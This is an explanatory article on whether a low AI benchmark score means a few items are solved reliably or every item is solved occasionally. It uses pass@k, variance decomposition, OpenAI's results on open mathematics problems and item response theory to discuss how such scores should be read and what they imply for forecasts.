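# What a low AI success rate means: a few items solved reliably, or every item solved occasionally

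## Two models that both score 5 per cent

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of items, which are questions, problems or tasks, with a rule for deciding whether a model has got each one right. Evaluators run a model on every item and publish the percentage it gets right as its score. The best models often score only a few per cent on a new and difficult benchmark, and readers tend to take the low score as a measure of how much the models still have to improve.

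A model can score 5 per cent in two different ways. It may solve one item in twenty every time and never solve the rest, which is the per-item pattern. Or it may solve each item about one time in twenty, which is the per-attempt pattern. The difference matters to anyone who can let the model try again, because retries add nothing in the first case and help a great deal in the second. It also affects forecasts of the next model's performance. Item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, makes this connection precise by placing models and items on one scale.

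The same model can get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next because language models usually produce text by random sampling. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software draws one of them. In greedy decoding, the software instead always takes the most probable piece, so it returns the same answer every time. When a model uses tools, such as a web browser or a booking system, chance events outside the model also affect the result.

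An attempt is one run of a model on one item, with no memory of earlier runs. The single-attempt success rate, p, is the chance that one attempt solves the item. It depends on the model, the item and the test conditions, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define it for a fixed configuration of model, surrounding software, environment and grader. The aggregate success rate, μ, is the average of p over all items, and a benchmark score estimates it. Most published scores rest on a single answer per item, as Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) point out in *Beyond the Singular*, so each item is marked right or wrong once and its p remains unknown.

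### One run of the test, then a second

Suppose two models take a test of 100 items. Model A solves the same five items on every attempt and never solves the other 95. Model B solves each item with probability 0.05 on every attempt. Both have an aggregate success rate of 5 per cent.

If each model attempts every item once, A solves exactly five. B solves five on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, and its total falls between two and eight about nine times in ten. If B happens to solve five, both result sheets show five ticks and 95 crosses, and nothing on either sheet identifies the model. A total of three would rule out A, but only because the example fixes A's total in advance. Nobody knows beforehand how many items a real model has mastered, and a total of three fits a model that always solves the same three items as well as it fits B. If the test makers drew their items at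 random from a large pool of which A has mastered 5 per cent, A is exactly as likely as B to produce any given result sheet.

A second run will nearly always separate these two models. A solves the same five items again and none of the other 95. Each of B's five earlier successes has a 5 per cent chance of recurring, so B should repeat 0.25 of them on average. It repeats none in 77 per cent of cases, and the chance that it repeats all five is about one in three million. B should also solve an average of 4.75 of the 95 items it missed the first time. Two runs are not enough for every pair of models. If a model solves only one item out of 100, there is only one success to check in the second run, and the result will often not show whether the model solves that item reliably or solves every item occasionally.

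Evaluators have two standard measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of items that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. For an item with single-attempt success rate p and independent attempts, the chances are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k,

and the figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its items. Model A has a pass@k of 5 per cent for every k. Model B's pass@k is 9.75 per cent for two attempts, 64 per cent for twenty and over 99 per cent for a hundred. On pass^2 the order reverses: A stays at 5 per cent and B falls to 0.25 per cent.

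Pass@k has to be calculated for each item before averaging. Putting the aggregate rate μ straight into 1 − (1 − μ)^k gives the right answer only if every item has the same p, as with model B. Otherwise the result is too high, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so its average across items is lower than its value at the average p. A score of 5 per cent is therefore compatible with a pass@20 anywhere from 5 to 64 per cent.

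One model can score higher than another on a single attempt but lower on pass@k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) shows this, calling the single-attempt average "accuracy" and pass@k "capability". A model that always solves ten of the 100 items and never solves the others has twice B's score on one attempt but less than a sixth of B's pass@20.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the k. That holds where a computer can check a proof or run a program against tests, but not for a medical opinion, where nineteen wrong answers and a right one may look much alike. Retries also don't help when the failure has a steady cause. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave models office-style tasks in simulated apps and then added everyday hazards, such as an email from an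 acquaintance that contradicts the user's instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93 per cent of the unaltered tasks on a single try. With all the hazards in place, its best of four tries reached only 44 per cent, and 12 of the 13 models that made four attempts showed a similar shortfall. The hazards had lowered p, on many tasks by too much for four attempts to make up the loss.

### Luck within items and differences between them

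The contrast between A and B has an exact form. Write 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, pick an item at random, and let the model attempt it once. The variance of the result is μ(1 − μ), which is 0.0475 for any model that scores 5 per cent. It is the sum of two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p,

where the average and the variance both run over the items. The first part is the within-item variance, the share that comes from luck on each attempt. The second is the between-item variance, which comes from some items being easier for the model than others. The proof takes one line. The first part equals μ minus the average of p², the second equals the average of p² minus μ², and the average of p² cancels when the two are added.

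For model A every p is 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) is zero on every item and the whole 0.0475 lies between items. For model B every p is 0.05, so p does not vary and the whole 0.0475 lies within items. The intraclass correlation is the between-item share of the total:

intraclass correlation = variance of p ÷ μ(1 − μ).

The intraclass correlation is 1 for A and 0 for B. It is also the correlation between the results of two attempts on the same item. It is easier to interpret through the repeat rate, the chance that a model solves an item again given that it has solved it once. The repeat rate rises linearly from μ when the intraclass correlation is 0 to 100 per cent when it is 1: repeat rate = μ + (1 − μ) × intraclass correlation.

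The split determines how much extra attempts reduce the uncertainty in a benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues treat the items as a sample from a larger pool and show that, with n items and k attempts on each, the variance of the score is the within-item variance divided by nk plus the between-item variance divided by n. More attempts shrink only the first term. After one run on 100 items, both A and B have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. After twenty runs, B's has fallen to about 0.5 and A's is still 2.2, because only testing A on other items would show more about how much of the pool it can solve. Treating all attempts as independent therefore understates the standard error when success rates differ between items. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, at success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard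 error of 0.025, while the correct calculation gave 0.073.

To measure the split, a second run is enough. For one item,

pass@2 − pass@1 = [1 − (1 − p)²] − p = 2p − p² − p = p(1 − p).

If a model solves an item with probability p, a second attempt adds a solve only when the first fails and the second succeeds, which has probability (1 − p)p. Averaged over the items, this is the within-item variance. It equals the gain from pass@1 to pass@2, which requires at least one success in two attempts. The drop from pass@1 to pass^2, which requires both attempts to succeed, is the same size, because p − p² = (1 − p)p.

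In practice an evaluator runs the test twice, counts the items on which the two runs disagree, halves the count and divides by the number of items. Model A's two runs never disagree, which gives 0. Model B's should disagree on an average of 9.5 items out of 100, which gives 0.0475, the correct value of 0.05 × 0.95. After halving, each disagreement counts as 0.5. Putting the item's observed success rate of one half into p(1 − p) would count it as only 0.25, so with two attempts that calculation gives, on average, half the true variance from chance.

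The attempts also need to be sampled at random, because greedy decoding gives the same answer every time and so makes any model look like A. The greedy answer may not be typical of the model's answers either. Zhang and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8 per cent with greedy decoding on a test of multi-step reasoning over stories, but averaged 29.0 per cent over 50 sampled answers per item.

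Real models lie between A and B. The standard errors in the same study imply an intraclass correlation of roughly a third for Llama 3.1 8B on the story test and roughly three quarters on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. A model C that solves ten of the 100 items half the time and never solves the other 90 also scores 5 per cent. Its within-item variance is 0.025, a little over half of the total variance of 0.0475, and its intraclass correlation is 0.47.

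Model C also illustrates a limit of the two-run method. Suppose model D always solves about 2.4 per cent of the items and solves each of the others about 2.6 per cent of the time. D has the same score, intraclass correlation and pass@2 as C, so two attempts per item cannot distinguish them, however many items are tested. With twenty attempts per item, C solves 10 per cent of the items at least once and D solves 43 per cent. Further attempts would raise only D's figure.

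| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate success rate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Pass@2 | 5% | 9.75% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Pass@20 | 5% | 64% | 10% | 43% |
| Pass^2 | 5% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Within-item variance | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Between-item variance | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Intraclass correlation | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Pass@2 depends only on the averages of p and p², while pass@20 depends on the averages of all the powers up to p²⁰, so two models can agree on the first two averages and differ widely on the rest. C and D differ on items that a model solves rarely but not never, and to find those an evaluator has to look at the items with no recorded successes.

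### What a row of failures can rule out

If a model fails an item n times in a row, its probability p of solving that item on a single attempt may be zero or just small. The chance of n failures is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would make n failures less than 5 per cent likely, which leaves values up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n of about twenty or more, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

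The bound is weak for the numbers of attempts that evaluators commonly make. One failure rules out only values of p above 95 per cent, five failures only values above 45 per cent, and twenty only values above 14 per cent. Model B has a 36 per cent chance of failing any given item twenty times in a row, and it would take 59 straight failures to conclude that p on that item is below 5 per cent. Kim and colleagues drew 256 answers per question. When none was correct, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that p was below about 1.2 per cent and classed the question as outside what the model could produce. They set the threshold above zero because a model that samples its text gives every possible answer some probability, so p is never exactly zero.

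Two runs can easily separate A from B because they test many items together, even though they give almost no information about any single item. In the second run, B makes 95 fresh attempts at items it missed in the first, and the chance that all of them fail is under 1 per cent. If a model does fail all 95, the average p over those items is probably no more than about 3 per cent, but a few of them could still have a high p and have failed twice by chance.

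When an item has no successes in repeated runs, the standard estimate of its pass@k is zero for every k, and so is the usual estimate of the standard error. Milletarì and Kundu warn that p may still be above zero. On a benchmark of 1,000 items that all had a p of 0.0116, about 50 would show no success after 256 attempts each.

The second is that the item itself may be faulty. Zhang and colleagues found 18 questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, that the larger Llama 3.1 70B got right at most one time in ten while giving much the same answer each time. They read these questions and judged 44 per cent to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Neither retries nor a better model can fix a wrong answer key, so such faulty items count towards the per-item pattern but do not measure ability.

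### 372 of about 4,000 open problems

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 papers of new results from an unreleased model. They contained solutions or progress on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given the model, which is an aggregate success rate of 9.3 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts full solutions at 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions of special cases at another 27 per cent, so the rate for full solutions alone is about 6 per cent. The count was still changing when they wrote, as OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

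According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. This is close to the one-run test described above, in which each item gets one attempt and is marked right or wrong. There were exceptions, including the most prominent result, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. That proof did not come from the standard procedure, so it is not evidence about p for a standard attempt.

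Alongside the papers, OpenAI released ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on the number of problems attempted, and an estimate of the computing used, which averaged the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. The announcement reports no repeated runs on the same problem and no success rate for any single problem, so it is unknown how much of the 9.3 per cent reflects luck and how much reflects difficulty.

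If the model made a second, independent attempt at all 4,000 problems, under the pure per-item pattern it would solve the same 372 and no others. Under the pure per-attempt pattern, it would solve about 35 of those again and about 337 new ones, and after twenty attempts at every problem the total solved would be near 3,400. The pure per-attempt pattern is hard to believe, because open problems surely differ in difficulty. But the published figures do not rule out a large role for luck, and one failed attempt is weak evidence that any particular one of the other 3,600 or so problems was beyond the model.

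The length of an attempt also matters. The same model on the same problems would probably have a higher intraclass correlation with three-hour attempts than with five-minute ones. In three hours an agent can try several approaches and drop those that fail, so one long attempt may contain many short ones. Some of the luck that would show up between five-minute attempts then averages out before grading.

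Measuring the split would only require retrying 100 of the 372 solved problems, rather than all 4,000. The 100 would be chosen at random, and the model would have no access to the published proofs. The retries would give an estimate of the repeat rate, and the intraclass correlation follows from that. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result costs between $100 and $1,000. At that rate, the 100 retries would cost between $10,000 and $100,000.

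## What "a 50 per cent chance" means in item response theory

An AI model's success rate on one item does not, by itself, limit its rate on any other. Item response theory connects these rates by giving each test-taker an ability, θ (theta), and each item a difficulty, b, on the same scale, and calculating the chance of success from the gap between them. Psychometricians, who study the statistics of psychological and educational tests, developed the theory for tests taken by people. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, date its foundations to the 1960s and list PISA and TIMSS, the large international surveys of school attainment, among its applications.

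If an evaluator treats an AI model as another test-taker, it matters what a 50 per cent chance refers to, and psychometricians have long disagreed about that.

### From a gap to a chance

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

chance of success = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and equals 0.5 when x is zero. A test-taker therefore has a 50 per cent chance on an item whose difficulty equals their ability. On an item of difficulty 2, someone with an ability of 1 has a gap of −1 and a chance of 1 ÷ (1 + e), or 27 per cent. On an item of difficulty 0, the same person has a 73 per cent chance. A chance of 5 per cent corresponds to a gap of about −2.94.

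In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch wrote the odds of success as the person's ability multiplied by the item's easiness. The θ and −b of the modern formula are the logarithms of those two factors, so a one-unit increase in either multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave every chance of success unchanged, so the zero point has to be chosen. Rasch set it by choosing one item as the standard.

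Rasch also showed how to estimate difficulties from right and wrong answers without knowing anyone's ability. If two items have difficulties 1 and 2, the model implies that 73 per cent of the people who solve exactly one of them solve the easier one. Ability cancels out of the calculation, leaving only the difference in difficulty, so the share should be the same among strong and weak test-takers. Researchers can check the model by splitting the test-takers into groups, by education for example, and seeing whether the share changes.

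The Rasch model assumes that the chance of success rises equally sharply with ability on every item. The two-parameter model, which Allan Birnbaum introduced in 1968, drops that assumption and gives each item a slope, a:

chance of success = σ(a(θ − b)).

Psychometricians also call the slope the item's discrimination, because a steep item separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it. With a slope of 3, the person of ability 1 has a chance of σ(−3), or 4.7 per cent, on the item of difficulty 2. With a slope of 0.5, the chance is 38 per cent. The chance is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty, whatever the slope.

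With a slope of 20, a test-taker succeeds 99.995 per cent of the time on an item half a unit below their ability and 0.005 per cent of the time on an item half a unit above it. As the slope grows without limit, the curve becomes a step, with success certain below a threshold of difficulty and impossible above it. This limit is called the Guttman scale, after the sociologist who described it in the 1940s. On a Guttman scale, anyone who solves a hard item also solves every easier one, so a person's total score shows exactly which items they solved.

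Model A, which always solves the same five items out of 100, fits a Guttman scale on which five items lie below its ability. Model B, which solves each item 5 per cent of the time, fits a Rasch model in which all 100 items have the same difficulty, 2.94 units above its ability. The slopes and the spread of difficulties determine which pattern a test-taker shows and how fast a score rises with ability.

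### A chance for each person, or a share of people

The formulas contain a probability but do not specify what is random. Borsboom's *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* illustrates the two possible answers with the item "2 + 2 = .." and an imaginary test-taker, John, whose intelligence is two standard deviations below average. Suppose the curve gives 0.70 for people at John's level. On the "stochastic subject" interpretation, John himself has a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly. On the random-sampling interpretation, 70 per cent of the people at John's level answer correctly. John is either one of them or not, and his own answer need not involve chance.

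Rasch held that the probability applies to the individual person. Critics such as the psychologist B. F. Skinner had complained that psychometrics dealt only with groups. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, Rasch (1961) offered his models as an answer, since each model specifies a probability distribution over one person's possible responses to one stimulus.

Some psychologists objected that every act has a cause, so a wrong answer is never a matter of luck. Rasch replied in *Objective Comparisons* (1964) that a clever person may miss an easy question because of a noise outside or irritation at being asked something so simple, and a weak candidate may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. A probabilistic model does not imply that people behave haphazardly, only that such a model can represent the data. Rasch added that no model is meant to be true, and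 that even in physics observations do not follow deterministic laws exactly. In the later paper Rasch took no side on whether answers ultimately have causal explanations.

This defence justifies using probabilities, but it does not show that they describe individuals. Unnoticed causes could vary from moment to moment within a person, or they could differ between people and stay fixed in each person. A chance model represents the data in both cases.

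The best-known case for the random-sampling interpretation is a presidential address by Paul Holland of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. In *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, Holland (1990) called the address "a decidedly one-sided view". According to Chen and colleagues, Holland saw strengths and weaknesses in both approaches but found random sampling the more solid basis for statistical inference. A statistician who treats people as a random sample estimates how ability is distributed in a population, instead of estimating each person's ability separately. With many people and many items, the two methods give similar estimates, so the choice affects what the numbers mean more than the numbers themselves.

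Borsboom repeats a blunter remark by Holland about the stochastic subject: "Like God, it is not needed." The model makes the same predictions about a table of answers without it. Borsboom does not think this settles the matter. Two theories can predict the same data even if only one of them is right, and a psychologist whose theory is about individuals has a reason to keep individual chances. The random-sampling interpretation also relies on a fiction, since nobody draws test-takers at random from people with exactly John's ability.

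### Local homogeneity

If everyone at John's level has a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly, about 70 per cent of them will. But a 70 per cent success rate at that level does not mean that each person has a 70 per cent chance. Half of them might have a 40 per cent chance and the other half might always succeed. The curve would still correctly give 0.70, though nobody at that level would have that chance.

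Local homogeneity is the assumption that each individual's chance equals the value on the curve. Ellis and van den Wollenberg (1993) showed in *Local Homogeneity in Latent Trait Models* that ordinary item response models do not imply it. They also proved that it is equivalent to the same model holding in every subpopulation of test-takers. For example, if some test-takers happen to know the trick to an item, they do better on it than their ability predicts, and local homogeneity fails.

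Comparing groups can therefore refute local homogeneity, but only if the researcher can identify the right group. People who know a trick to one item may have nothing else in common. Borsboom concludes that the assumption cannot be tested for people, because it concerns how a person would respond to the same item many times with no memory of earlier attempts.

### Erasing Mr Brown's memory

Psychometricians have a standard thought experiment for those repeated tests, which Borsboom traces to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erases his memory of being asked, and asks again. Mr Brown is undecided, so his answers vary, and after many rounds the proportion of favourable answers is his probability of giving one. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook uses the thought experiment as the basis for a person's "true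 score", the average score they would get over endless repetitions of a test with no memory of the earlier ones.

Real people remember their earlier answers, learn and get tired, so no series of tests on one person has the required properties. Rasch had faced the same problem. In experiments on perception, a researcher can show someone the same faint stimulus hundreds of times and measure the chance of detection directly. But scores on intelligence tests improved somewhat after a single repetition, and Rasch expected people to recognise several of the questions after a few more. He got around the missing repetitions by assuming that the odds of a correct answer are the person's ability multiplied by the question's easiness.

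Language models do not present this obstacle. Answering a question does not change a model's parameters, which are fixed in training, so each new attempt starts from the same state. The attempts can run one after another or at the same time in separate copies. Borsboom mentions the psychologist William Rozeboom's version of the thought experiment, in which a researcher tests many replicas of the same person. Testing many copies of the same language model is an ordinary way to run a benchmark.

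The source of the variation is also known. Borsboom names repeated throws of dice as a procedure that would satisfy the theory's requirements, and the random sampling of a language model's text comes close to that. The stochastic subject therefore describes how an AI model works, and the model does have a chance of success on each item.

The match still depends on how the test is run. If an agent keeps notes or files from one attempt to the next, the later attempts do not start fresh. If the developer updates the model during the test, the attempts come from different test-takers. The evaluator must also keep the sampling settings fixed and avoid greedy decoding.

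Once these conditions are controlled, an evaluator can test local homogeneity by running an AI model 20 times on an item where the fitted curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. If local homogeneity holds, the model will succeed 6 to 14 times in about 96 per cent of such tests. Twenty successes, or none, would show that the curve does not describe that model on that item.

### What one run per item cannot separate

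Without the extra runs, the curve does not help. Borsboom cites Robert Wood's 1978 demonstration that coin tosses, with heads scored as right answers and tails as wrong ones, fit the Rasch model perfectly. Every "test-taker" has the same ability, every "item" has the same difficulty, and every chance of a right answer is 50 per cent.

Now suppose that each person tosses the coins once, writes down the results and hands in the same sheet at every later sitting. Nobody could distinguish the first sheets from those of people who toss new coins each time, however many people or coins there were, because every possible set of sheets is equally probable in both cases. At a second sitting, though, people who toss again repeat a head half the time, while people who copy the old sheet repeat it every time.

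The same argument applies to real tests. Statisticians fit item response models by choosing the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. To calculate that probability, they multiply the chance of success for each right answer and one minus that chance for each wrong answer, and none of these factors refers to a second attempt. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about the older theory of true scores. Without further assumptions, results from a single sitting are not enough to work out how much of the variation in total scores comes from true differences and how much from measurement error.

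For AI benchmarks, the ambiguity is often about a share of items more than a share of test-takers. An evaluator may fit a curve to one AI model's results on many items, with difficulty on the horizontal axis. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, instead uses the time skilled humans need for a task on that axis. If the model attempts 20 items at the 50 per cent point once each and solves ten, the fitted curve is the same whether it would solve those ten every time and the others never, or has an even chance on all 20.

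### Missed differences that look like chance

A single difficulty scale leaves out much about an item, and what it leaves out shows up in the curve as apparent chance. The 2020 paper *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions* gives a made-up example with six mathematics items. Half of the test-takers solve items 1 to 3 and fail items 4 to 6, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone scores three out of six and half of the people solve each item, so a Rasch model assigns everyone the same ability and every item the same difficulty. It then gives each person a 50 per cent chance on each item, even though the person's group determines every answer.

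In this example, the mistake is visible in the answers. If they were independent coin tosses, one person in eight would solve all of items 1 to 3, but half of them do. Researchers can detect missed differences of this kind because many test-takers share them, but they can't detect a peculiarity that affects one test-taker on one item, because a single answer looks the same whether it results from luck or a fixed gap in knowledge.

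Rasch found a shared difference of this kind in an intelligence test. The model fitted the letter and number puzzles well, but the slopes varied from item to item in the verbal analogies and figure problems. Rasch had tightened the time limits on those two parts because they had turned out too easy, so their scores mixed reasoning with speed. When he grouped people by how many items they had completed, the model fitted again.

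The effect on the slope can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Suppose an AI model solves an item every time if its ability exceeds the item's difficulty for that model, and never otherwise, so that no attempt involves any luck. The evaluator knows only an estimated difficulty, b, which misses the real one by a random error. If the errors follow a logistic distribution with spread s, the share of items with estimated difficulty b that the model solves is

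share solved = σ((θ − b) ÷ s).

This is the two-parameter curve with a slope of 1/s. When s is 1, an AI model of ability 1 solves 27 per cent of the items that the evaluator places at difficulty 2, as in the Rasch example, but it solves the same ones every time. Poorer estimates of difficulty make s larger and the curve flatter. A flat curve can therefore mean that the model's success varies from attempt to attempt, or that the evaluator has ranked the items badly for that model.

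Both causes can operate together. Suppose luck on each attempt and errors in the estimated difficulties are equally large and both normally distributed. The resulting curve has almost the same shape as the logistic one. At the 50 per cent point, the items' single-attempt success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The intraclass correlation among those items is one third, and a model that has solved one of them has a two in three chance of solving it again. That chance would be one half if luck were the only cause, and 1 if errors in the difficulties were. A single run per item produces the same curve in all three cases.

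## Which pattern predicts faster improvement

Suppose model A always solves the same five items out of 100, model B solves every item one time in twenty, and each has a successor with one more unit of ability. If all the items have the same slope, B's successor will score higher than A's, and higher than the successor of any other model that now scores 5 per cent with unequal success rates across items. How far A's successor falls behind depends on how difficult the other 95 items are, and repeated runs of A give little information about that.

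### The slope times the within-item variance

A model's expected score is the average of the item curves at its ability. Psychometricians call the sum of those curves the test characteristic curve, a term that Briggs, in *Test Characteristic Curves, Information Functions, and SEM*, explains with a three-item example. If every item has the same slope a, then

score = average of σ(a(θ − b)),

where the average runs over the items. The rate of improvement is the derivative of this score with respect to ability θ. The derivative of σ(x) is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and the chain rule contributes a factor of a. An item that the model solves with probability p therefore adds a × p(1 − p) for each unit of ability, and averaging over the items gives

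rate of improvement = a × average of p(1 − p) = a × within-item variance.

The within-item variance equals the gain from pass@1 to pass@2, so running a test twice measures the rate of improvement, up to the factor a.

For a given score μ, the within-item variance is largest when all items have the same success rate, because then none of the total variance μ(1 − μ) lies between items. In terms of the intraclass correlation,

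rate of improvement = a × μ(1 − μ) × (1 − intraclass correlation).

At a slope of 1, model B gains 4.75 percentage points per unit of ability at first, and model A gains practically nothing.

B also stays ahead after larger gains. A rise of Δ in ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by the same factor, c = e^(aΔ), which turns a success rate of p into cp ÷ (1 + (c − 1)p). Like the formula for pass@k, this function flattens as p rises, so a model whose success rates vary across items gains less on average than one with the same score spread evenly. If slopes are equal and both models gain the same amount of ability, no model that scores 5 per cent today can overtake B.

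B's success rate of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19. At a slope of 1, a gain of one unit raises the odds to 2.72 to 19, or a success rate of 12.5 per cent. A gain of two units gives 7.39 to 19, or 28 per cent, and a gain of three gives 20.1 to 19, or 51 per cent. The score rises faster as it approaches 50 per cent because p(1 − p) grows from 0.0475 at a success rate of 5 per cent to its maximum of 0.25 at 50 per cent.

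*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same quantity to choose test items. An item's information about a model's ability is a²p(1 − p), which peaks where the item's difficulty equals that ability. The items a model solves about half the time are therefore the best for measuring its ability, and they also add most to its score as it improves.

### What five certain successes leave open

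How quickly Model A's score rises depends on how far the 95 items it does not solve lie above its ability. Suppose they all lie 10 units above it, with a slope of 1. Model A's chance on each is then about 0.005 per cent, and a three-unit gain in ability raises that only to 0.09 per cent, so the score stays at about 5 per cent. If the items lie only 5 units above its ability, the same gain raises the chance on each from 0.7 to 12 per cent, and the score rises to about 16 per cent.

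A few runs often fail to distinguish the two cases. If the 95 items are 5 units away, the chance of seeing no success on any of them is 53 per cent in one run and 28 per cent over two runs. It takes five runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If the items are 7 units away, the chance is still 42 per cent after ten runs. But a gain of five units would raise the score to 16 per cent if the items were 7 units away, and to only 5.6 per cent if they were 10 units away.

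The current rate of improvement is also a poor predictor of larger gains. With the 95 items 5 units away, the score initially rises by 0.6 points per unit, but it rises by an average of 3.6 points per unit over the next three units. Models C and D from the first section both score 5 per cent with a within-item variance of 0.025, so both start by improving 2.5 points per unit. C soon runs out of items it can improve on, but D can keep improving because it has a small chance on nearly every item.

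| Expected score at a slope of 1 | Now | Gain of 1 | Gain of 2 | Gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B: every item at 5% | 5% | 12.5% | 28% | 51% |
| Model D: 2.4% of items always solved, the rest at 2.6% | 5% | 9% | 19% | 37% |
| Model C: ten items at 50%, the rest far out of reach | 5% | 7% | 9% | 9.5% |
| Model A, with the other 95 items 5 units away | 5.6% | 7% | 9.5% | 16% |
| Model A, with the other 95 items 10 units away | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

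With steeper slopes, the model's successes give even less warning of improvement. As the slope grows without limit, the within-item variance shrinks to zero, but its product with the slope approaches the density of items at the model's ability, meaning the share of the test's items per unit of difficulty at that point. The score is then the share of items whose difficulty lies below the model's ability, so it rises as fast as the model passes new items.

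A model with a pure per-item pattern can therefore improve exactly as fast as B. Suppose a model always solves 50 items on a test of 1,000 with very steep slopes. If 75 more items lie within the next unit of ability, 155 within the one after and 234 within the third, the score goes from 5 to 12.5, 28 and 51 per cent, as B's does at a slope of 1. If all 950 unsolved items instead lie just over one unit away, the score stays at 5 per cent for one unit and then jumps to 100. This is consistent with the result for equal slopes, because the items in these tests have much steeper slopes than B's.

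At any slope, the rate of improvement is a weighted average of the density of items around the model's ability, with the nearest items counting most. With a slope of 1, 90 per cent of the weight falls on items within 2.94 units of the ability. The model solves these items between 5 and 95 per cent of the time, so repeated runs will identify them. With a slope of 20, 90 per cent of the weight falls within 0.15 units. Items one unit harder than the model's ability could still determine the next model's score, but the current model will practically never solve them.

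To find such items, an evaluator needs information from outside the model's own results, and human judgement is a weak substitute. For each of six datasets, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of the items from the answers of more than 4,000 language models, then compared these estimates with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and answer length. Most of the correlations were close to zero, and some were negative. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems.

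Results from stronger models are better evidence, but the best model on a new benchmark has no stronger model to compare with. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that items nearly every model fails also give little information about any one model.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), researchers gave small models extra training on a task and used their scores to predict how much training computation a model would need to do the task without the extra training. The predictions worked up to about four times the small models' training computation on GSM8K and on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and up to about twice on two other tests.

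### Shallow slopes and lucky guesses

The advantage of the per-attempt pattern disappears if B's items have shallow slopes. At a slope of 0.3, the model must gain 9.8 units (2.94 ÷ 0.3) to go from solving an item 5 per cent of the time to solving it half the time. A gain of three units would lift B's score only to 11.5 per cent. With the same gain, a version of model A whose 95 unsolved items had steep slopes and were spread evenly over the next 20 units would reach 19 per cent.

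The size of a unit of ability is arbitrary. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the slope leaves every chance of success the same. So a slope of 0.3 is shallow only compared with something else on the same scale, such as the slopes of other tests or the number of units that models gain in a year.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has built a common scale of this kind. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks and fits an S-shaped curve to each one. A steep curve suggests that models will soon reach the top of the benchmark, while a shallow one separates models over a wider range of ability.

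A benchmark's slope can differ from the slopes of its items, however. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one logistic curve per benchmark and interprets its slope as a measure of the spread in task difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* similarly notes that questions of equal difficulty make a test very sensitive within a narrow range of ability, while questions of varied difficulty make it weakly sensitive over a wide range. A benchmark curve with a slope of 1 can come from identical items with a slope of 1, or from very steep items whose difficulties follow a logistic distribution with a spread of 1. The two benchmarks would give the same scores at every level of ability, but the first would show the per-attempt pattern and the second the per-item pattern.

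A forecaster who knew the whole benchmark curve could ignore whether a low score came from a few items solved reliably or every item solved occasionally. But on a new benchmark where every model scores below 5 per cent, only the bottom of the curve has any data. Repeated runs help there because they let the forecaster estimate each item's success rate while it is still too low to affect the score much.

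Some shallow slopes indicate faulty items. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a curve with its own slope to each item, using the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, and found that many of the items with shallow slopes were mislabelled. If the answer key is wrong, a model succeeds only when it happens to make the same mistake. It might do so one time in twenty, and a better model might do so less often.

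Guessing can also produce a 5 per cent success rate without any progress towards the answer. On a multiple-choice question with 20 options, a model that picks at random is right one time in twenty. Psychometricians allow for this with a third item parameter, the guessing rate g:

chance of success = g + (1 − g) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Differentiating this gives a rate of improvement for one item of

a × (p − g)(1 − p) ÷ (1 − g).

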